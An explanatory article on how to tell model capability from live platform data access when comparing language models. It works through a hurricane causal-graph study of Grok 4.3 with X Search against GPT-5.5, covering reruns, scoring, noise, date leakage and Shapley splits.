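# Separating model capability from data access when comparing language models that use live platform data

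## Why a higher score may reflect better data

Large language models such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions using both what they learned in training and material they look up while answering. Grok's developer, xAI, is affiliated with the social network X (formerly Twitter), and Grok can search posts there directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has no such tool. If one of the two scores higher on a task about current events, either a better model or better data could be the reason.

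Suppose an emergency agency asks Grok and GPT-5.5 what people are posting about a hurricane, including which roads are flooded, where the power is out, and what caused what. Grok can fetch posts itself, while GPT-5.5 has only the posts the agency pastes in. If Grok gives the fuller answer, it may have read the posts better or simply had more of them, and the agency can't tell which from the answer alone. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of these two models on hurricane posts in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, and they caution that their scores describe each model together with the data it could reach.

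*Model capability* is how well a model does a task with given information. A *system score* is the score of a model together with its data sources, tools and settings. *Native platform access* is a model's built-in ability to search a platform's posts through a tool from the model's provider. The numbers listed for "Grok" and "GPT" in a results table are often system scores, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of capability.

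An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A storm leaves 100 facts to discover. Model A searches the platform, finds posts that contain 80 of those facts, and picks out three quarters of them, so it reports 60. Model B receives a fixed file of posts that contains 60 of the facts and picks out nine tenths, so it reports 54. Model A wins. Now switch off Model A's search and hand it the same file. At its old rate it reports 45 facts, and Model B wins by nine. (Real models need not keep the same rate on a shorter file, which is one reason to run the test instead of calculating it.)

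Both results are correct. An agency that wants to know which product serves it better should compare 60 with 54, at least if it can't get Model B more posts. A researcher who wants to know which model does more with the same information should compare 45 with 54.

Searching somewhat blurs the division between capability and data access, because finding posts is a skill. A model that writes good queries gathers better evidence than one that writes poor ones, even from the same archive. If the task includes searching, search skill is part of capability, and the fair comparison gives both models the same search tool rather than the same file of posts.

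### What X Search gives Grok

A provider's own platform search is the most direct route to posts. As of October 2026, xAI's developer documentation, *X Search*, lists four functions for Grok's tool. Keyword search accepts X's advanced search operators and sorts results by "Top" or "Latest". Semantic search matches meaning instead of exact words, so a query about flooded streets might return a post about a car floating past a porch. User search finds accounts by name or description, and thread fetch retrieves a post with its parent posts and replies.

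Once a developer turns on the search tool, Grok selects which functions to call and how often, then uses the results to write an answer with citations. Because Grok generates its own queries, the same question can retrieve different posts on different runs, so some of the variation in its scores may come from the posts it retrieves rather than how well it interprets them.

Developers can restrict the search to as many as 20 accounts or exclude as many as 20, but not both in one request, and they can set a start and an end date. The tool ignores a date in the wrong format, so a typo can leave the search without the intended limit. A more serious problem for testers is that the filters apply to keyword and semantic searches but not to thread fetches. If a tester wants only posts from before a hurricane's landfall and Grok opens the thread under an early post, the results could still include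 replies from afterwards.

Two tests of "Grok with X Search" can also differ in whether Grok could view the images and videos in the posts it found. Developers can enable each, but both settings are off by default. A photograph of a washed-out bridge may contain information that the post's text lacks.

xAI charges $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 user profiles, on top of the usual charge for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Repeats count: a post that turns up in two searches costs twice. A sample usage record in the documentation shows two searches that fetched 44 posts and 3 profiles, which comes to 25 cents before token costs. A thousand questions of that size would cost about $250. Developers can save money by capping the number of search rounds, which means that the evidence behind a system score depends partly on the tester's budget.

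Grok searches the open web with a separate tool. xAI's *Web Search* explains that Grok uses it to search and browse web pages, and that developers can limit it to five domains or block up to five. Since either tool works with or without the other, "Grok with search" could mean X posts only, web pages only, or both. A report that does not specify which leaves out much of what was tested.

### Licences and training data

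Companies without a social network can get platform data by contract. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit that would let it use Reddit's Data API, which provides "real-time, structured, and unique content", for ChatGPT and new products (OpenAI, 2024). Google also has a licence. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) put the value of Reddit's agreements with the two companies at hundreds of millions of dollars. After Reddit reported its results at the end of July 2026 without announcing another agreement, its shares fell 21 per cent in a day.

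So Grok is not the only model that may have better access to a platform's data. On a task about what Reddit users think of a new phone, ChatGPT might have the better data, and Grok might need the data supplied in a file. It is less clear whether OpenAI's arrangement gives ChatGPT native access to Reddit. According to the announcement, ChatGPT will include Reddit content, but that is not the same as a search function that outside testers can call, filter and switch off. X also sells posts to developers, under certain conditions.

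A model can also learn from posts during training. Its *prior knowledge* is what it learned in training and can use without any supplied evidence. X has changed its rules on training more than once. Morris (2024), in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, reported that from November 15, 2024, X's privacy policy would let third-party "collaborators" train models on user data. X later barred ordinary developers from training models on its content. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, dates this change to June 4, 2025, and suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts, perhaps with exclusive deals in mind. X's developer agreement for pay-per-use customers prohibits them from using its content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model".

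The two policies are compatible, since X may grant a chosen partner what it denies to everyone else. Neither policy can remove posts from models that have already trained on them. Old training data may supply much of the answer to a question about a storm from several years ago, but it supplies background at most for a storm that made landfall this morning.

### How often Grok cites X

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that Grok's access to X matters in use. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared through public links. For Grok and the search service Perplexity, it also includes the sources that each answer cited. Of 14,415 Grok conversations, 8,242 (57 per cent) contained sources. Those conversations cited X 40,624 times, an average of nearly five citations each, and Wikipedia 12,507 times, so X was cited about 3.2 times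 as often.

Perplexity's sources look very different. Of its 17,305 conversations, 8,545 (49 per cent) contained sources. They cited English Wikipedia (2,919 times) more often than Reddit (1,642) or the US National Institutes of Health (1,339). Yan and colleagues do not name X among Perplexity's leading sources.

These counts show that the two products use different evidence in their answers, but not why. xAI built Grok into X, so Grok users may ask more questions about X posts, and people who share a conversation publicly are not a random sample of users. The collection periods also differ, with Perplexity's beginning in April 2023 and Grok's in December 2024. Citation counts also don't measure whether the cited posts improved the answers. Yan and colleagues note that heavy use of social media may make answers more timely but also expose them to bias and unstable information.

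### Reaching X without a native tool

A model without native access to X can still see some of its content. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only X usernames and asked them to infer each user's age, gender, political orientation and socioeconomic status. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Llama-3-8B-Web, an open model with a browser.

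For one part of the study, the team created 48 X accounts for fictional people. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each, and research assistants published them over 15 days while the accounts were private. The team then made the accounts public for 24 hours and questioned the models. X suspended 21 accounts, which left 27. The other part used 1,384 real accounts whose owners had described themselves in a 2018 survey.

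All three models attempted every request and used material from posts, replies, bios and profile pictures in their responses. On the survey accounts, GPT-4o and o3 were right more than half the time on every attribute, except for o3 on politics. Alizadeh and colleagues compare this with random guessing among three or four options (two for gender), which is a weak baseline. They merged the three middle answers on class and on politics into one, and a single age group ran from 25 to 64, so always giving the most common answer would probably have beaten random guessing by a wide margin.

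Accuracy is weaker evidence that the models read the accounts than the content they took from newly created accounts, which they could not have seen in training. The models also answered for suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture remained visible, and were about as accurate there on gender and politics. A Mistral model gave mostly wrong answers, and when the team asked it to explain them, it responded that it could not access individual accounts. The survey accounts are old enough that Alizadeh and colleagues expect their posts to be in Grok's training data and, most likely, ChatGPT's.

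This indirect access has limits that matter for the hurricane case. In the team's pilot tests, new posts took 24 to 48 hours to become available to most models. During a flood, that delay could last the whole emergency. It may also have limited the models' performance in the study, since the new accounts were public for only 24 hours. The models also started from a username, and looking up a known account is much easier than finding every useful post about a flooded district from unfamiliar accounts, which a platform's own search offers.

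A model with "no native access" to X lacks a built-in tool for reading posts, but it may still see an unknown number of them through web search. To test how a rival does without X, a tester has to turn off the rival's web search or at least block X from the results. Even then, the rival keeps what it learned in training.

### A public ranking of models with their search tools

Scores on Search Arena, a public website for comparing models that search the web, combine capability and access in one number. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better response. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the site's first seven weeks, which produced 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Each model ran with its own provider's search, so Gemini used Google Search, the OpenAI models used OpenAI's web search, and Perplexity's models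 used Perplexity's. By March 26, 2026, the site ranked 23 "LLMs with integrated web search", including entries from xAI, on 335,858 votes (Arena, 2026).

Testing models with their search tools attached is sensible for someone choosing a product, since people use them that way, but the results are much weaker evidence about the models alone. In the early data, Perplexity's sonar-pro model won 63.9 per cent of its contests with a large search context, which gave it more retrieved material, and 57.6 per cent with a medium one. The underlying model was the same in both settings. The same change made no significant difference for GPT-4o, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for the extra material.

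Miroyan and colleagues also entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search. Against models with search, it won 90 contests and lost 126, with 99 ties. Those opponents were different models and also had search, so the gap reflects both differences. In the site's general chat section, where fewer questions require looking things up, the team compared Gemini with and without search directly. The version with search won 143 contests and lost 156, with 245 ties, which is not a reliable difference. On factual questions, however, voters there preferred the version with search.

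Visitors tended to vote for answers with more citations, and the association was nearly as strong for citations that were irrelevant to the claim (a coefficient of 0.273) as for citations that supported it (0.285). Answers that cited social media also did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues present these results as correlations. But if the citations themselves influenced votes, a model that can cite a platform's posts could gain votes from the links alone, even if the posts did not improve its answer.

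## Rerunning Grok 4.3 on the posts given to GPT-5.5

To find out whether a model's lead comes from better data, a tester can do a *same-input rerun*, repeating the test with every model given the same material and no other access. Jeong and colleagues did this in an appendix to their hurricane study of May 2026. With its own access to X, Grok 4.3 had beaten GPT-5.5 by 0.04 on one storm and 0.05 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Grok read only the posts that GPT-5.5 had read, its leads shrank to 0.01 and 0.02.

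On that score, most of Grok 4.3's lead disappeared when it was given only the posts that GPT-5.5 received. But the leads were small to begin with, and other scores from the same runs give a quite different split between the effects of data access and model capability.

### Turning posts into a causal graph

Emergency managers want to know what caused what during a storm, because the cause often determines the remedy. If a hospital loses power, it matters whether wind brought down a line or water reached the generator. Social media posts contain some of this information, but people rarely say what caused what. Someone posts that the street is under water, and an hour later that the lights are out, and readers have to decide whether the two are related.

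Jeong and colleagues asked models to read such posts and produce a causal graph, a set of factors joined by arrows from causes to effects. They used 9,824 posts about Hurricane Irma, which struck the Caribbean and Florida in 2017, and 10,662 about Hurricane Harvey, which flooded south-east Texas the same year. They divided the posts into batches of 20 (492 for Irma and 534 for Harvey) and ran each test ten times. The prompt included an instruction to search the platform if the model could. Grok 4.3 was able to search it, while GPT-5.5 had only the posts in its batches.

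The posts came from two public collections. Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) built the first, described in *CrisisMMD*, from tweets gathered by keyword during the hurricanes and in the weeks just after, about 3.5 million for Irma and 6.7 million for Harvey. They kept only English tweets with at least one image, so the collection has no text-only pleas for help. They also removed near-duplicates and drew a random sample of about 4,000 tweets for each hurricane. The second collection, HumAID, has about 77,000 hand-labelled tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, according to *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025).

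Jeong and colleagues built a reference graph for each storm from the official reports of the US National Hurricane Center and used it as an answer key. The Harvey report is *Hurricane Harvey* by Blake and Zelinsky (2018), though the study's reference list credits it to the team that wrote the Irma report. *Hurricane Harvey* explains that the storm stalled near the Texas coast for four days and dropped more than 60 inches of rain in places, and that the rain caused catastrophic flooding. A report like this supports an arrow from heavy rain to flooding.

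These reports were prepared over months using rain gauges, aircraft measurements and casualty records, none of which appear in a file of tweets. *Hurricane Irma* (Cangialosi, Latto and Berg, 2018) first appeared six months after the storm and has since been revised three times, once to update the casualty figures for Florida. A model reading posts from September 2017 may therefore miss a link because nobody had posted about it yet. It may also find a real link that the official report omits, and the study's scoring counts that as an error.

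### How the study scores a graph

The study takes its measures from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), but uses simpler rules for what counts as correct. The factors are the graph's nodes and the arrows are its edges. *Precision* is the share of what the model produced that also appears in the reference graph, and *recall* is the share of the reference graph that the model found. The study calculates both separately for nodes and edges.

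In an invented example, the reference graph is a chain with three edges. Heavy rain causes flooding, flooding closes roads, and closed roads delay rescues. A model names three of the four factors (heavy rain, flooding and closed roads) and draws two arrows. The arrow from heavy rain to flooding is correct, but the one from closed roads to flooding is backwards.

All three of the model's nodes are in the reference, so its node precision is 1. The reference has four nodes, so node recall is 0.75. One of the model's two arrows is correct, so edge precision is 0.5. The reference has three arrows, so edge recall is 0.33.

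The F1 score in the study pools nodes and edges:

F1 = 2 × (matched nodes + matched edges) ÷ (all nodes and edges in both graphs)

In the example, the model matched three nodes and one edge. The reference graph has seven items and the model's graph has five, so F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ 12, or 0.67. But the model got only one of the three causal links right, and F1 for the edges alone would be 2 × 1 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Naming factors is easier than connecting them, so a model that names them well but connects them badly can still get a respectable pooled score.

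Jeong and colleagues also report how many arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn the model's graph into the reference. In the example the number is two, because one arrow must be reversed and another added. They then divide this number by the number of possible arrows between the reference factors, which is 4 × 3 for four factors.

These two numbers imply that the real reference graphs have eight factors each. In the rerun, Grok's graphs for Irma were 10.0 changes away from the reference on average, or 0.18 after dividing by the number of possible arrows. Dividing 10.0 by 0.18 gives about 56 possible arrows, which is 8 × 7, the number for eight factors. The figures for Harvey (8.4 and 0.15) give the same result. The edge scores suggest that each graph has roughly a dozen arrows.

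The models read around 10,000 posts per storm, and the study graded them on about 20 items. On graphs of this size, a difference of 0.03 in F1 equals about half a correct item per run, and Grok's entire lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one correct item per run.

### Splitting the lead by subtraction

These are the average F1 scores over ten runs:

| | Irma | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 with native access | 0.75 | 0.71 |
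| Grok 4.3 on the supplied posts | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 on the supplied posts | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The middle row shows the same-input rerun, which divides the lead into two parts. The *access effect* is the change in one model's score when a tester adds a data source and changes nothing else. The *remaining gap* is the difference between two models' scores when both receive the same inputs.

For Irma, the access effect is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03 and the remaining gap is 0.72 − 0.71 = 0.01, for a total lead of 0.04. For Harvey, the access effect is also 0.03 and the remaining gap is 0.02, for a total lead of 0.05. Access therefore accounts for three quarters of the lead on Irma and three fifths on Harvey.

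Those fractions are imprecise because the scores are rounded to two decimals, so a gap of 0.01 could be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02. The study also measured the effect of access only for Grok, since it did not test GPT-5.5 with the platform's data.

There is also some doubt about what the 0.03 measures. Jeong and colleagues write that in the rerun Grok received "exactly the same public post batches used for GPT-5.5", which suggests that in the main test it worked from its own searches instead. If so, the 0.03 shows that the posts Grok found were slightly more useful than the supplied batches, and the figure could have been negative if Grok had searched badly. If Grok had both the batches and the search tool in the main test, the 0.03 is what searching added to the batches, which better fits the definition of an access effect.

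In either case, the size of the effect depends on how well the file of supplied posts was prepared. Researchers had already cleaned and sampled the posts, and human annotators had labelled them for relevance to disaster relief. A less carefully prepared file would probably have lowered Grok's score in the rerun and made its native access look more valuable. The effect also includes Grok's skill at searching.

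### Other scores give a different split

Edge recall, the share of the reference arrows that a model found, is closer to what an emergency manager would care about than pooled F1. On Irma, Grok scored 0.57 with native access and 0.43 on the supplied posts, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.45. Native access accounts for all of Grok's 0.12 lead, because without it Grok's recall dropped by 0.14 and fell slightly below GPT-5.5's.

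The results for Harvey are nearly the reverse. Grok's edge recall was 0.44 with access and 0.42 without, and GPT-5.5's was 0.37. Access explains only 0.02 of Grok's 0.07 lead, and the other 0.05 remains when both models are given the same posts.

Each reference graph has about a dozen arrows. Native access helped Grok find between one and two more correct arrows on Irma and hardly any more on Harvey. The F1 pooled over both storms gives an access effect of 0.03, which hides this difference.

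On Harvey, native access lowered Grok's edge precision from 0.71 to 0.62. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of arrows a model drew relative to the size of the reference graph. By this measure, Grok drew about 20 per cent more arrows with access, but only about 5 per cent more correct ones. The F1 for arrows alone, which combines precision and recall, was roughly 0.51 with access and 0.53 without. Since the arrows did not improve overall, the 0.03 gain in Harvey's pooled score must have come from naming more of the right factors.

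The extra arrows may not all be mistakes. Posts about a flooded city describe many real causes and effects that a meteorological report would not usually mention, such as a closed pharmacy that leaves people without medicine. Saklad and colleagues accept an arrow in their benchmark if either the reference graph or the source text supports it. Jeong and colleagues accept only arrows that the reference graph supports, so a model that reads more posts and reports more of what is in them can lose precision even when the posts support its arrows. Checking Grok's extra arrows against the posts it found would show whether this happened.

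The pooled F1 is of little use to an agency that minds one kind of error much more than the other. An agency that would rather chase a false lead than miss a real one should give more weight to recall, and would conclude from the Irma results that native access is very useful. One that has no time to check false leads might prefer Grok without the search, based on the Harvey results.

### How much of the difference could be chance

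Grok's answers vary from run to run even with the same posts, so its average over ten runs depends partly on chance. In the rerun, Grok's F1 was 0.72 ± 0.03 on Irma and 0.68 ± 0.02 on Harvey. The calculations here assume that the number after the ± is the standard deviation over the ten runs (the typical distance between one run and the average), which is how Saklad and colleagues label the same notation.

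Grok's node recall on Irma in the rerun, 0.99 ± 0.04, also supports the assumption. With eight factors and ten runs, Grok had 80 chances to find a factor, and its recall averages 0.99 only if it found 79 of them. So nine runs scored 1 and one scored 0.875. The standard deviation of those ten scores is 0.04, as reported, while their standard error is 0.01.

The standard error measures the uncertainty in an average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For Grok's rerun, it is 0.03 ÷ √10, or about 0.009, on Irma and about 0.006 on Harvey. The difference between two averages is less certain than either average because chance affects both. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

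The F1 scores in the study have standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05. If the other score in each difference has a standard deviation in that range, the standard error of the difference is 0.011 to 0.018 on Irma and 0.009 to 0.017 on Harvey. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least about twice its standard error before one rules out luck.

The access effect of 0.03 is 1.6 to 2.6 standard errors on Irma and 1.8 to 3.4 on Harvey. This is decent evidence that native access helped in these tests, especially since the effect appears on both storms. The remaining gap on Irma is less than one standard error, so it could easily be zero or slightly negative. On Harvey it is 1.2 to 2.2 standard errors, which at most suggests a real difference.

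Both parts of the split also depend on Grok's score in the rerun, so a score that was low by chance would make the access effect look bigger and the remaining gap look smaller by the same amount. If Grok's true average on the supplied Irma posts were 0.73 instead of 0.72, a difference of about one standard error, the lead would divide evenly into 0.02 and 0.02. That uncertainty is too large to support the claim that access explains three quarters of the lead.

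The differences in edge recall are clearer. The standard errors here assume that the other scores varied as much between runs as Grok's did in the rerun (0.05 on Irma and 0.04 on Harvey). The access effect of 0.14 on Irma is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The remaining gap of 0.05 on Harvey is nearly three. The other two differences, both 0.02, are about one standard error and may be due to chance. The contrast between the storms therefore looks real, although it does not appear in the F1 table.

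### Does Grok's lead come from reasoning as well as access?

Jeong and colleagues attribute Grok's lead to both its reasoning and its access to the platform. Their rerun is better evidence for the role of access than for the role of reasoning.

If Grok reasoned better about causes, it should still be ahead when both models read the same posts. On Irma it was ahead by 0.01 in F1, well within the noise, and behind by 0.02 in edge recall. On Harvey it was ahead by 0.02 in F1 and by 0.05 in edge recall. So only the Harvey results are some evidence of better reasoning. Jeong and colleagues describe the F1 scores in the rerun as "comparable" to those of GPT-5.5. That is a fair description, but it fits poorly with attributing part of Grok's original lead to reasoning.

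A remaining gap could also have causes other than reasoning. Both models were trained on information about these hurricanes, and one may have retained more about Harvey. Jeong and colleagues also ran models on uninformative posts, which is relevant to this possibility. Models also differ in how many arrows they draw, and a model that draws more will tend to have higher recall even if it interprets the posts no better.

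Reasoning might still contribute in a way that the rerun would miss. Grok needs judgement to decide what to search for and which results to believe. The rerun removes this judgement along with the search tool, so it attributes the effects of both to data access. If Jeong and colleagues mean that Grok reasons well while searching, their results are compatible with that claim but do not test it.

### Ten runs, but only two storms

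The standard errors above measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the same test on the same posts. We can learn very little from them about results on the next hurricane. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. *Prediction noise* is the variation when a model answers the same question again. *Data noise* is the variation from testing on one set of questions rather than another equally good set. The total variance is the sum of the two, and the spread over repeated runs measures only prediction noise.

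Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a benchmark score as

variance = (variance between problems + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of problems

More runs shrink only the middle term. In a test of 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts, a model always passed or always failed on most problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and by at most 23 per cent for any model.

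The hurricane study has two problems, since each storm is one problem. Two storms are too few to estimate well how much scores vary between storms, but Saklad and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They had models draw causal graphs from 292 academic papers, and most models' F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across papers. That is at least four times the spread between runs in the hurricane study. The 0.20 figure probably overstates the variation between hurricanes, because the papers covered many subjects and their graphs had from 5 to 140 factors.

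If scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between storms and 0.03 between runs on the same storm, the standard error of a model's average score is about 0.142 with two storms and ten runs each. An infinite number of runs on those two storms would only lower it to 0.141, while 20 storms with one run each would lower it to 0.045. HumAID has posts from 19 disasters, but someone would have to build a reference graph for each, which would presumably take the most work.

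This calculation is about one model's score. A comparison between models can be more precise because a hard storm is hard for both, so much of the difficulty cancels when one subtracts their scores. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. So it made sense for Jeong and colleagues to run each test ten times, but their design includes too few storms.

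If we treat the two storms as a sample, the average access effect on edge recall is 0.08 (0.14 for Irma and 0.02 for Harvey), and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.08 ± 0.76. The results therefore don't show whether access would help or hurt edge recall for a third storm. The access effect on F1 was 0.03 for both storms, but the edge scores suggest that this match is a coincidence rather than a sign of a stable effect, since the gain on Harvey came from the factors and much of the gain on Irma came from the arrows.

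Irma and Harvey may also have more in common with each other than with future emergencies. Both were major hurricanes that hit the United States within about two weeks of each other, before Twitter became X, and the supplied posts come from the same kinds of collections. An earthquake in a country where few people post in English could give a very different result.

### Searching in 2026 for storms from 2017

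The supplied posts date from the storms and the weeks around them, but Grok's searches ran more than eight years later. OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026) gives April 30, 2026 as the release date of Grok 4.3, and the study appeared in May. Jeong and colleagues do not report limiting the searches by date. Grok could therefore have found posts written after the outcome was known, such as anniversary threads, news about lawsuits, and engineers' explanations of which reservoirs had overflowed and why.

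The study graded Grok against a graph built from the Harvey report, and Grok could even have found a summary of that report on X. The report came out on January 23, 2018. Two days later its lead author, Eric Blake, went through the main findings in a long series of tweets, which Houstonia's *Even the National Hurricane Center is Blown Away by Their Harvey Findings* (2018) reproduced. They covered the record rainfall, the rarity of the flooding in parts of south-east Texas, and the absence of deaths from storm surge. A search on X for Harvey's effects on Houston might well return that thread.

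There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the Harvey scores are weak evidence against it. A model that had found a summary of the report should have matched the report's arrows much better, but Grok's edge recall on Harvey rose by only 0.02. The big gain was on Irma. Later accounts of Irma also exist, and the scores can't show whether Grok used them.

The study's access effect does not cleanly measure the advantage Grok would give the emergency agency during a live hurricane. Later accounts would not exist yet, so if hindsight produced part of the 0.03, Grok's advantage would be smaller than the study suggests. But a live search could also find posts from the last few minutes that no prepared file would contain, which might make the advantage larger.

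A date limit would have helped, although X Search's current limits don't apply to thread fetches. According to xAI, the range excludes the end date, so a tester who wants posts through September 30, 2017, has to enter October 1. Grok's responses list each search call and cite posts, so anyone who kept the study's raw output could check the cited posts' dates and count how many came after the storms.

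Research on web search suggests that date limits need checking. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 forecasting questions with known answers and searched for pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo, at least one result contained major information from after the cutoff. They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions from 2025. With pages free of later information, its Brier score (a measure of forecasting error) was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer, the score fell to 0.11.

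Much of that leakage came from web pages changing after publication, which posts mostly don't do. Website owners update old articles, and a page from 2016 may have a sidebar with headlines from 2023. A post on X has its own timestamp, so a date limit there should work better. Search ranking is harder to fix. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 and got prominent results about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special link to that conflict until the 2023 attack. The search engine's ranking seemed to reflect later events. Something similar could happen on X if the search favours posts that people shared widely afterwards. A tweet from August 2017 that correctly predicted which neighbourhoods would flood would then be easier to find, because people shared it after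 learning it was right.

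## Giving the other model the platform's data

The rerun removed Grok's access to X. Jeong and colleagues did not run the opposite test, which would leave Grok as it was and give GPT-5.5 the platform's data. An emergency agency that already uses GPT-5.5 would want to know the result, because it might be able to buy posts from X instead of switching to Grok. The agency can't tell from Grok's access effect how much GPT-5.5 would gain, since the same posts may help one model more than another.

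For example, in the invented storm with 100 facts, access raised the number of facts Model A reported from 45 to 60, because its search found posts containing 80 of the facts and the fixed file held only 60. Model B reports nine tenths of the facts it is given, so with the posts that Model A found, its total would rise from 54 to 72. Access adds 15 facts for Model A and would add 18 for Model B, because Model B misses less of the extra material.

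*Interaction* is the difference in the access effect between models, here 15 − 18 = −3 facts. It depends partly on the scale used. Both totals rise by a third, so a tester who compared percentages would find no interaction.

### Two ways to add up the same lead

A full test has four cells, one for each model with and without the platform's data. These are the F1 scores for Irma, with a letter for each model and a 1 for platform data:

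| | Supplied posts only | With platform data |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | G0 = 0.72 | G1 = 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | P0 = 0.71 | P1 = not tested |

Grok's lead in the main test is G1 − P0, or 0.04. Two things differ between those cells, the model and the access, and a tester can change them in either order. Changing the model first gives

G1 − P0 = (G0 − P0) + (G1 − G0)

The first bracket is the gap between the models on the supplied posts, and the second is Grok's access effect. Changing the access first gives

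G1 − P0 = (P1 − P0) + (G1 − P1)

Now the first bracket is GPT-5.5's access effect, and the second is the gap between the models when both have platform data. Both sums always come to 0.04, but they can divide it very differently. The difference between the two access effects is the interaction:

interaction = (G1 − G0) − (P1 − P0)

The hurricane study has three of the four scores. With the Irma numbers, the formula becomes 0.03 − (P1 − 0.71), or 0.74 − P1. The other three scores don't determine P1, so repeating those measurements would not help. Anyone who treats Grok's 0.03 as the value of access for any model assumes that GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.74 with platform access.

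There are reasons to doubt that assumption in both directions. GPT-5.5 already named all eight of Irma's factors in every run, so more posts could help it only by improving its arrows or removing wrong factors. Jeong and colleagues also describe it as conservative about drawing arrows, so it might leave out some that the extra posts support. On the other hand, it found slightly more of the correct arrows than Grok when both read the supplied posts. If platform data raised its edge recall by as much as it raised Grok's (0.14), GPT-5.5 would reach 0.59 and pass Grok's 0.57.

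### Three invented scores for GPT-5.5

The table fills the empty cell with three invented scores. None of them comes from a test.

| Invented P1 | Interaction | Model changed first | Access changed first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | access 0.03, model 0.01 | access 0.03, model 0.01 | access 0.03, model 0.01 |
| 0.71 | 0.03 | access 0.03, model 0.01 | access 0, model 0.04 | access 0.015, model 0.025 |
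| 0.78 | −0.04 | access 0.03, model 0.01 | access 0.07, model −0.03 | access 0.05, model −0.01 |

At 0.74, access helps both models equally and the order makes no difference. This is the only case in which "access explains three quarters of the lead" is true without further conditions.

With a score of 0.71, GPT-5.5 gains nothing from the platform's data. Changing the model first attributes 0.03 of Grok's lead to access, but changing the access first attributes the whole lead to the model. Both calculations are correct. The 0.03 gain requires both Grok and the data, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

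If GPT-5.5 scores 0.78 with the platform's data, it overtakes Grok by 0.03. That would mean Grok led in the main test only because GPT-5.5 lacked the data, even though Grok is also slightly ahead when both models have only the supplied posts.

The last column is the Shapley split, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed dividing a group's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Here only the model and its data access change, so there are two orders. At P1 = 0.71, the share for access is (0.03 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.015, and the share for the model is (0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.025.

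The Shapley split weights both orders equally, so it assigns half the interaction to access and half to the model. That is reasonable for someone who wants one summary of a past result and has no reason to prefer either order. But the four scores are more useful than any division of the lead to an agency deciding what to buy, which starts with GPT-5.5 and no platform data. In the 0.71 case, buying posts would gain it nothing, whatever share the split assigns to access. In the 0.78 case, buying posts would gain it 0.07, while switching to Grok with X access would gain it 0.04.

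The averaged access effect can be estimated more precisely than Grok's alone because it uses all four cells. The three measured F1 scores for Irma each have a standard deviation of 0.03 over ten runs. If the fourth did too, the standard error would be about 0.013 for Grok's access effect, 0.009 for the averaged effect and 0.019 for the interaction. An observed interaction of 0.03 would then be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A tester would need about 32 runs in each cell for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of that size, and the result would apply only to Irma.

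### Handing over the posts that Grok found

One way to fill the fourth cell is to give GPT-5.5 the posts that Grok retrieved. Jeong and colleagues report, as a limitation of their study, that xAI's access restrictions prevented them from downloading these posts.

xAI's current documentation is inconsistent about whether developers can get them. According to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*, the response shows which searches Grok ran but not what they returned. According to xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, xAI leaves out this output by default because it can be large, and developers can opt in to receive it. The opt-in settings for xAI's own software kit include one for X Search, but those for the Responses API, its other main interface, do not. xAI last updated both documents on October 10, 2026, so the dates don't show which is right. Nor does xAI describe what the X Search setting returns,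 and a tester would have to try it to see whether full posts come back.

A developer who has only the links to Grok's sources may still be able to give the other model the text of the posts. According to xAI's *Citations*, each response includes the addresses of all the sources Grok encountered, even those it left out of its answer. The address of a post contains its ID, which a developer can use to buy the text from X. The 44 posts in xAI's sample usage record would cost 22 cents.

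A tester should compare the number of links with the number of posts that xAI reports as fetched. The fetched count will often be higher because it includes repeats, quoted posts and every post in a thread. But a very large difference could mean the list of links omits much of what Grok read. The rebuilt file also doesn't show the order in which Grok received the posts, and it may be missing any images that Grok viewed.

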